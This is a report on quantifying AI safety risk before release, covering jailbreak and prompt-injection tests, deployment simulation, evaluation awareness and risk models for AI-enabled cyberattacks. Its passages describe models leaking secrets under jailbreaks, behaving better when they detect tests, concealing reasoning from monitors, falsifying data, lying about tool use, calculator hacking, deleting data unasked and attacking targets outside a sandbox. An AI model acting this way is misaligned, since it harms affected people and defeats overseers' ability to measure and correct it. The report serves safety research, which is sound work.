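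The main experiment is a password game. A system prompt gives Qwen3-0.6B a secret password and tells the model never to reveal it, and each query is an attempt to extract the password. About one query in 300 ends with a string of characters that a program had optimised to jailbreak the model, so a test of 44 queries usually contains none, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, which lowered the typical error from 1.8 orders of magnitude to 0.3. Training the model directly to lower its risk reduced the squared error less than sixfold, as did correcting the forecasts without changing the model.

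In a second experiment, an agent crossed a grid while avoiding traps. The method reduced the squared error 14-fold, about as much as ordinary training for a higher reward did.

A gentler version of the training, designed to keep the model as close as possible to the original, reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. It improved the forecast for 33 of the 40 sets of WildChat prompts not used in training.

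### Whether a predictable model is safer

Training a model to be easier to forecast can make it more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, training can close the gap by raising the risk of the test queries. This happened when Schwarzer and Niekum removed the rule against raising risk in an earlier version of the training, which kept each split fixed. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

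With the rule in place, the main method lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. At that level the better forecast has little practical value, because probabilities of 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻⁴¹ are both negligible. Training directly for lower risk reduced the leak probability about as much but changed the model more. The gentler training lowered the highest leak probability by 2.6 orders of magnitude, leaving risks large enough for a forecast to matter. But the rule acts only on the training queries, and at least one prompt in each of the 40 WildChat sets became riskier, by a factor of about ten in the worst case.

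A risk score may also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. In the first runs on WildChat prompts, the probability of an offensive first word fell by dozens of orders of magnitude and the forecasts improved, but the models had stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve ordinary behaviour had been applied to the wrong token. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for their method, and they corrected the mistake in later, gentler runs.

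The password score depends only on the first token of a reply, so a model could improve its score by leaking the password later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of three versions of Qwen3-4B. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where it appeared only after the first token. Neither the version trained for predictability nor the one trained directly for lower risk ever leaked it. This is reassuring about the prompts they sampled, but even if the replies had all been independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the leak rate at about one in 2,700.

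The training also needs examples of the rare failures it is meant to make predictable. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords and new sets of prompts, but only of the kinds they had trained on. If a jailbreak is missing from both the training collection and the test, the model has not been trained to make the risk from that jailbreak match the forecast.

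## Do failure rates from tests carry over to real use?

Extreme-value forecasts extend a test result to many more queries from the same source, but real users send a different mix of queries than a red team does. Far fewer of their queries, as a share of the total, are hostile, and far more are everyday requests such as recipes and cover letters. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. A developer has to correct for both differences before applying a test's failure rate to real use.

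### Weighting each kind of query by its share of use

To correct for the mix of queries, a developer sorts them into k kinds that don't overlap. If kind i makes up a share wᵢ of real use and fails at the rate pᵢ, then

overall failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

The shares add up to 1. In an invented case, red-team prompts fail 2% of the time, all other queries fail once in 10 million (10⁻⁷), and one conversation in 100,000 resembles the red-team prompts. Counting each conversation as one query, the overall rate is

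0.00001 × 0.02 + 0.99999 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷ + 1 × 10⁻⁷ = 3 × 10⁻⁷

The overall failure rate is about 67,000 times lower than the red team's 2%. If the share of hostile conversations rises to one in 1,000, the overall rate rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, even though the model hasn't changed.

| Share resembling red-team prompts | Overall failure rate | Failures in a billion conversations | Part due to hostile conversations |
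|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 120 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,100 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.01 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,100 | 99.5% |

The 2% is the easiest of the three inputs to measure, since 1,000 red-team prompts would produce about 20 failures. The share of hostile conversations is harder to measure because a random sample of 100,000 past conversations would contain one on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. The failure rate on ordinary queries is the hardest. If testers ran 10,000 ordinary queries without a failure, the upper bound on that rate would be 3 in 10,000. Ordinary queries make up nearly all of use, so the bound on the overall rate would be about the same, which is a thousand times the estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁷.

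Deciding which conversations "resemble" the red team's is also a reference class problem. The 2% applies to those conversations only if the users are about as skilled as the red team.

A model's failure rate on a hard test is a poor guide to its failure rate in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The hard prompts are real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave.

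| Kind of failure | Failure rate on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39 | 146 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63 | 331 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 14 | 1,234 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 11 | – |
| Extremism | 0% | 5 | – |

No single factor converts failure rates on the hard prompts into failure rates in use. Violence had a much higher failure rate than sexual content on the hard prompts but was eight times rarer in use, and two kinds of failure that never occurred on the hard prompts did occur in use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that OpenAI published with the model, warns that error rates on its hard prompts do not represent average traffic.

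### How attackers change the mix

The weighting formula assumes a fixed share of hostile queries, but attackers respond to how the model behaves. Suppose every attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a 2% probability of success, an attacker needs 50 attempts on average. If the developer halves that probability to 1%, the average rises to 100. The number of hostile queries doubles, which cancels out the lower success rate, so the number of failures stays the same. A developer who used the old share in the formula would expect the number of failures to halve.

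If attackers instead give up after 50 attempts, the proportion who succeed falls from 64% to 39%. This 38% reduction is still smaller than the 50% the formula would predict with a fixed share.

The number of attackers can change too. Some will move to another company's model if their attacks fail on this one, and others will arrive when a working jailbreak spreads online. A more capable model may also attract people who had no use for the old one. The share of hostile queries sent to the old model is therefore only a starting point for estimating the new model's share.

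Testers can allow for persistence by giving each attacker a fixed number of attempts. In one of OpenAI's tests, attacking programs read each reply and adjust their approach, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt. Gray Swan, a company that makes red-teaming tools, allowed 15 attempts in a test of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The estimated probability of at least one success, averaged over the behaviours tested, was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. To turn such a figure into a forecast, the developer needs to know how many attackers there are and how long they persist, but not how many queries they send in total.

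OpenAI's jailbreak tests also leave out some of the released product's safeguards, such as separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. Even with the right mix of attackers, the tests would measure the failure rate of the model alone, which would be higher than the rate users see.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. Let a be the share of test queries that the model recognises. Then

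measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

If a model fails once in 1,000 queries in real use, but recognises 90% of test queries as tests and never fails on those, the measured rate is one in 10,000. A larger test would estimate the same wrong figure more precisely. If the model recognised every test query, it would pass a test of any size, and the rule of three would give an upper bound that didn't apply to real use.

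One way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to show it a complete transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) used this method and reached the conclusion stated in its title. Researchers can also search a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it is in a test. They can search more broadly for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. Both searches miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has.

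A model's recognition that it is being tested biases the result only if it changes the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested four models on harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages, with and without a cue that the prompt was part of a safety test. All four models refused more often with the cue. The judge did not see the cue, so knowing about it could not have influenced the scoring. Real tests are rarely labelled this openly, so the experiment is better evidence of the bias's direction than of its usual size.

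The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. A model may take careless or hostile actions because it believes nothing around it is real. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra very difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for instance by contributing malicious code to a public software project. It went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. If it attacks targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, those rates overstate how often it would attack real ones. The institute has not determined whether this is so, and it notes that models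 from other developers have called parts of a real environment simulated before going out of bounds.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links the different effects to what a model thinks the test is for. A model is more likely to comply with a prompt when its reasoning treats the prompt as a test of capabilities. The paper therefore recommends reporting how often each interpretation occurs instead of a single rate of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured.

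Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives an example of how much a model's awareness of being tested can weaken a result. In one simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. The usual 95% interval for Astra's rate is 0.10% to 0.27%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting Apollo reported and in 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

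### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to solve both problems at once with *deployment simulation*. They took real conversations with the current model and had the new model write the next reply.

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations, keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model replies to the message.
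3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. For each listed kind, they fix a judge and count the failures. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

A random sample of real users' conversations contains each kind of query in roughly the same proportion as real use, so evaluators don't have to estimate those proportions. The conversations also contain few signs of a test, since real users wrote them.

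The study used about 1.3 million conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply to a large part of ChatGPT's traffic, but not all.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as hate, help with violence or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. A version of GPT-5 judged every reply.

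The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results from real use. The revised forecasts were therefore made after release but without knowledge of the outcome. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

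Before a release, a developer wants to know whether each kind of failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's hard prompts in the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any hard prompt, so the test could not show a change. Across all tracked kinds of failure that changed by at least that much, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

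The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

Those two figures look less impressive next to the much simpler forecast that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. GPT-5.4's failure rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so any method that separates common failures from rare ones will get a high correlation. The published GPT-5.4 figures alone give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both, but the worst error is a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the old rates.

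| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The main hypothesis that Williams and colleagues had registered was that the simulation would beat the old rates. They scored each forecast p against the K failures they later observed in N replies:

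score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better, and a forecast raises the score most when it is far too low for a common failure. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur 66% of the time. The test therefore did not support the hypothesis. A few common failures largely determined the outcome. Predicting the rise in lying about tools greatly improved the simulation's average score, but its forecasts for fabricated facts worsened the average by about as much, and those for calculator hacking worsened it further.

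Williams and colleagues reply that many of the rates were similar for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made the old rates hard to beat. The simulation did better than the old rates on 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on 3of the other 9. Developers most need warning of large changes, but this comparison favours the simulation because it selects failures for which the old rates were wrong by at least that factor. Nobody can make that selection before release. When a simulation forecasts a large change, the developer still has to decide whether the change is real or an error in the simulation.

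Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the more dangerous direction. Doubling every forecast would still have left those five too low.

The simulation did better in the comparison with hard prompts. Williams and colleagues converted hard-prompt results into estimated rates by fitting a line for each kind of failure through the results of three earlier models. The simulation's forecasts beat these estimates for 6 of 9 kinds of harmful content (p = 0.047). For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt, so its estimated rate was 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4. However, the team corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count the result as confirmation. With the forecasts they had registered before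 release, the p-value was 0.13.

### Where the errors came from

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while appearing to run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

A forecast can miss because users send the new model different queries, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, after its release. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

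forecast / observed = query error × environment error

query error = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations) / (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations), both simulated with GPT-5.4

environment error = (simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) / (observed rate of GPT-5.4)

The two errors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1. Environment errors caused most of the largest misses, including the one on calculator hacking. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that sampled replies differently from the real product, and they have since changed that software.

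An engineering fault is easier to fix than a shift in what people ask. The error from such shifts was small, but it was measured over a period when each model was fairly similar to the one before. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in model capabilities, when users might start making requests that don't appear in any old conversation.

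Traffic also changes while a model is in service. For a typical kind of failure, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. The team sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks that using only the most recent ones might give better forecasts.

The audit for unlisted failures had one success, in a retrospective test. Williams and colleagues ran it on a simulation of the GPT-5.1 release, in which calculator hacking first appeared, and it detected the behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. They conclude that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. This assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times.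 Detecting one fairly common behaviour retrospectively is weak evidence for the second assumption.

### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 on real conversations, replayed conversations and a range of ordinary tests, including coding and mathematics benchmarks.

| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Ordinary tests |
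|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2% to 26.8%, in alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The tests were easy to spot because of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from users trying out the model informally or wanting help with schoolwork.

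These results are good evidence that replaying removes the obvious clues. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older model began, and it might notice the difference in style. Later results from GPT-6 Astra suggest evaluation awareness can return. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so the gap between 0.76% and 9.6% may partly reflect differences between models.

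### Agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then asked a version of GPT-5.4 to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4's internal coding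 tasks with the same model, it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

OpenAI has kept using the method. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate the new model's rates of prohibited content, and the GPT-6 Astra card describes a simulation on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

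Astra may have behaved better partly because it noticed the simulation. OpenAI excluded every task on which either model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than its predecessor. This makes it less likely that awareness alone explains the improvement, but the check misses any awareness that Astra's written reasoning doesn't mention. The same card reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its chain of thought contains, and less likely to include incriminating information there. The judge also mistook simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time, less often than in the earlier study.

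The comparison is between two simulations, so it forecasts a change but does not confirm one. OpenAI treats it more as evidence about use inside the company than about the public release, because employees and public users give the model different tasks.

### Forecasts from public chats

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations or check its forecasts against the private logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

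Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought, which makes some kinds of dishonesty harder to judge. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 when the chain of thought was hidden from the judge, but this difference could be due to chance.

The averages hide much larger errors for some kinds of failure. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the analysis to five models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the observed rate. But for six kinds of failure closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations in their WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Conversations this short give a model few chances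 to misreport a long task.

Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll say ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures. The agreement doesn't show that WildChat predicts how often another company's model fails in use, because the comparison included no private data from the other companies.

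### Failures that occur once in ten million conversations

For failures that occur at least a few times in 100,000 replies, deployment simulation usually estimates the rate in real use to within a factor of two or three. It also predicts better than hard prompts do whether such a failure will become more common. OpenAI says the method's limit is about one failure in 200,000 messages.

If a model fails once in every 10 million conversations, a simulation that replays one million conversations has a 9.5% probability of containing a failure. One failure in that sample would give an estimated rate of one in a million, which is ten times too high. The developer would need to replay 30 million conversations to have a 95% probability of seeing at least one failure. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in a million would then produce about ten false alarms for each real failure. Yet if the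 rate per message were also one in 10 million, ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic of about 2.6 billion messages a day would contain about 260 such failures daily.

Replaying also keeps the user's messages fixed. An attacker in an old conversation was responding to the old model's refusals, and the simulation ends after the new model's next reply, so it doesn't capture what the attacker would try next. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts from simulating several turns, but they were testing forecasts in general, and persistent attackers are a tiny part of the traffic.

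They suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for it, as in importance sampling. In the invented case, a developer who searched 1.3 million past conversations would find about 13 that resemble the red-team prompts, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 22. At the 2% failure rate, hostile conversations would contribute 1 to 3.4 failures per 10 million conversations. This estimate is usable if the new model attracts the same attackers.

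Oversampling doesn't help measure failures in conversations that nobody thought were risky. In the invented case, those conversations account for a third of all failures and fail at a rate of one in 10 million. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher than that, the developer would need about 30 million ordinary conversations without a failure.

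## How does a probability of failure become a probability of harm?

A developer can accurately forecast how often a model will fail in real use and still not know how much harm the failures will do. Most failures hurt nobody, but a few could hurt many people, and those few can account for nearly all the harm.

Suppose that of every 10,000 failures, 9,990 do no damage, nine cost $1,000 each and one costs $10 million. The average is about $1,000 per failure, nearly all of it from the one large loss. An analyst who investigates 1,000 failures at random has a 90% chance of finding no large loss, and would then estimate the average at about 90 cents. A sample large enough to measure the failure rate can therefore be much too small to measure the average harm.

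### An event tree

An *event tree* starts from one event and branches wherever the outcome could go more than one way. The analyst gives each branch a probability that assumes everything before it has happened, then multiplies along the path that leads to harm. Nuclear and aerospace engineers use such trees in *probabilistic risk assessment*, which Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, extend to AI models. Their simplest example has three steps:

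P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

A longer tree might start from 10,000 failures a year in which a model gives useful help with hacking (the figures are again invented).

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the help | – | 10,000 |
| The user is willing and able to attack | 5% | 500 |
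| The user could not have managed without the help | 10% | 50 |
| Account monitoring misses the misuse | 20% | 10 |
| The attack succeeds and does damage | 5% | 0.5 |

One failure in 20,000 leads to harm. The expected number of harms is 0.5 a year, and if the cases are independent, the probability of at least one in a year is 39%.

Each probability has to describe the cases that reach that step. Monitoring might miss 20% of all misuse but 60% of misuse by skilled attackers, who know how to hide it. At the 60% miss rate, the expected number of harms would be 1.5, and the probability of at least one would be 78%, compared with 39% at the 20% rate. A developer who thinks the two miss rates are equally likely should average the two probabilities of harm, as with two possible failure rates.

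The third row is a simplification, since a model's help is seldom either decisive or irrelevant. It may raise an attacker's probability of success or encourage more people to try. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) therefore estimates the expected damage with a new AI capability and subtracts the expected damage without it. Counting all the attacks in which someone used a model would overstate the harm the model caused.

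An event tree covers only the routes to harm that somebody thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues also use *fault trees*, which work backwards from each harm to its possible causes, to find routes that the event tree missed. Any route that both methods miss counts as zero in the total.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often combine several safeguards, such as refusal training, output filters and account monitoring. This approach is called defence in depth, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it. In the paper's example, safety methods that each fail 10% of the time have a combined failure probability of 1%. This figure is correct for two methods that fail independently, and the paper examines whether real methods do.

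If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss 0.01%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, both miss 1%, which is a hundred times as many. The individual miss rates can't show where between these figures the truth lies. (The joint rate could even be zero, if each safeguard caught everything that the other missed.)

Safeguards can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose 2% of attacks are skilled, and each safeguard misses half of the skilled attacks and none of the others. Each safeguard then misses 1% of all attacks. If the two fail independently on skilled attacks, both miss a quarter of them, or 0.5% of all attacks. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give 0.01%, which is fifty times too low.

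Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one event defeats several barriers. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where a tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety practice at the Large Hadron Collider, gives such causes their own term. With q for the probability that a common cause defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ for their miss rates otherwise,

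P(both miss) = q + (1 − q) × q₁ × q₂

If q is 0.1% and each barrier misses 1% of attacks overall, about 0.11% of attacks get past both barriers. That is eleven times the rate for independent barriers, and the common cause accounts for more than 90% of the attacks that get past both.

Software components often don't fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately by different people to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Programmers with similar training tend to make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also describes a newer study of programs that twelve AI models wrote for 224 problems, in which a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent programs would have given.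 *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports that layered AI safeguards also failed together more often than multiplying their miss rates predicts.

A developer can measure the dependence between safeguards by running them all on the same attacks. Suppose two safeguards each miss 100 of 10,000 attacks. If their failures were independent, the second would miss about one of the 100 attacks that the first missed. If it missed thirty, that would be clear evidence of a shared weakness. The result applies only to attackers like the ones in the test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes feeding red-team results into an "uplift model", which estimates how much the obstacles created by safeguards would deter misuse in practice.

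### Asking experts for the missing probabilities

Developers can test safeguards, but nobody can run an experiment to find out how many criminals would attempt an attack. Analysts ask experts instead, as nuclear regulators do. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has used expert estimates to connect benchmark scores to real damage.

The pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), covered one step of a cyberattack on a large company: a criminal group's development and deployment of malware. Experts were told that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. They then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes to solve the easiest task and 5.5 hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the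 group's probability of success if its AI model could reliably solve that task but none harder. Their estimates averaged 30% to 35% for the models of the time and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts had discussed the tasks in two separate groups, and the groups' estimates diverged. For a puzzle that took humans 42 minutes, the final answers ran from 35% to 45% in one group and from 27% to 28% in the other. One group thought that a model able to solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that real malware development is too messy for isolated puzzles to reveal much about it. Because members of a group influenced each other, the seven answers may amount to little more than two independent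 opinions. More puzzles wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the groups disagree about whether puzzles are the right evidence. Murray and colleagues recommend experiments that compare people's success at realistic tasks with and without AI.

### SaferAI's nine cyberattack models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine complete scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each estimates a yearly loss:

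expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

The probability of success is itself the product of one factor for each stage of the attack, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. The experts give a best guess and a range for each factor at several levels of AI capability. A computer then draws values from those ranges many times to produce a distribution of losses.

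Nine of the 43 invited experts made estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, covering ten factors at each of five capability levels. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, the exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

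The best AI models of late 2025 raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly for a reason unrelated to AI. The original ranges were lopsided, with a small probability of very large values, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. This lowered the average even when the experts expected little change.

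In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts' estimates of probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, estimates that are each 70% too low for attackers, attempts and damage make the total too low by a factor of 37. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates. The human average was also above the middle half of its distribution, so a minority of very high values largely determined it.

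Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, with no safeguards, and that defenders don't improve. They also treat most factors as independent. Suppose 100 and 1,000 attempts a year are equally likely, and so are success rates of 1% and 10%. If the number of attempts and the success rate are independent, the expected number of successes is about 30 a year. If the higher values always occur together, perhaps because easy attacks attract more criminals, it is about 50.

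A commenter on SaferAI's summary objected more basically that experts would do better to estimate the total damage directly. Attacks may multiply once they become profitable, and defences may improve once losses mount. An expert can allow for this in an overall estimate, but a fixed formula can't. The commenter added that if experts agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total, using the formula hides their disagreement. SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to answer, and that a total alone wouldn't show which step to defend. It conceded that it didn't know whether the gain from better narrow estimates outweighs the error from combining them.

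### Comparing a model with direct estimates

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), tried both approaches on one threat, data-destroying *worms*, which are programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. Their model multiplies capability, willingness and damage for each of five classes of attacker. They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records, and 17 to 21 people answered in each round.

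The respondents considered a future in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the rare kind of exploit that such a worm needs. Under that assumption, the model implies roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year of extra expected damage from the first large worm. When asked directly for the probability that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, the median expert gave 41% and the median forecaster gave 15%. Both figures are at least three times what the same groups gave without the AI advance.

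But the direct answers were inconsistent. Without the AI advance, the experts' probabilities implied about $2.4 billion a year of expected damage. When the survey asked about the total damage from all such worms, the median expert's answer came to about $15 billion. The forecasters' two figures were about $1 billion and $10 billion. The second question also covers smaller and later attacks, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to cause most of the damage, and they find the higher figures implausible. So asking for the total directly doesn't avoid the problem, because the answer can change several-fold depending on the question.

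The respondents had also read a draft of the report, so their broad agreement with it is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Their forecasts of AI progress now look too slow. The median expert expected the AI advance in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better than earlier models at writing exploits.

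### Broad bands instead of exact figures

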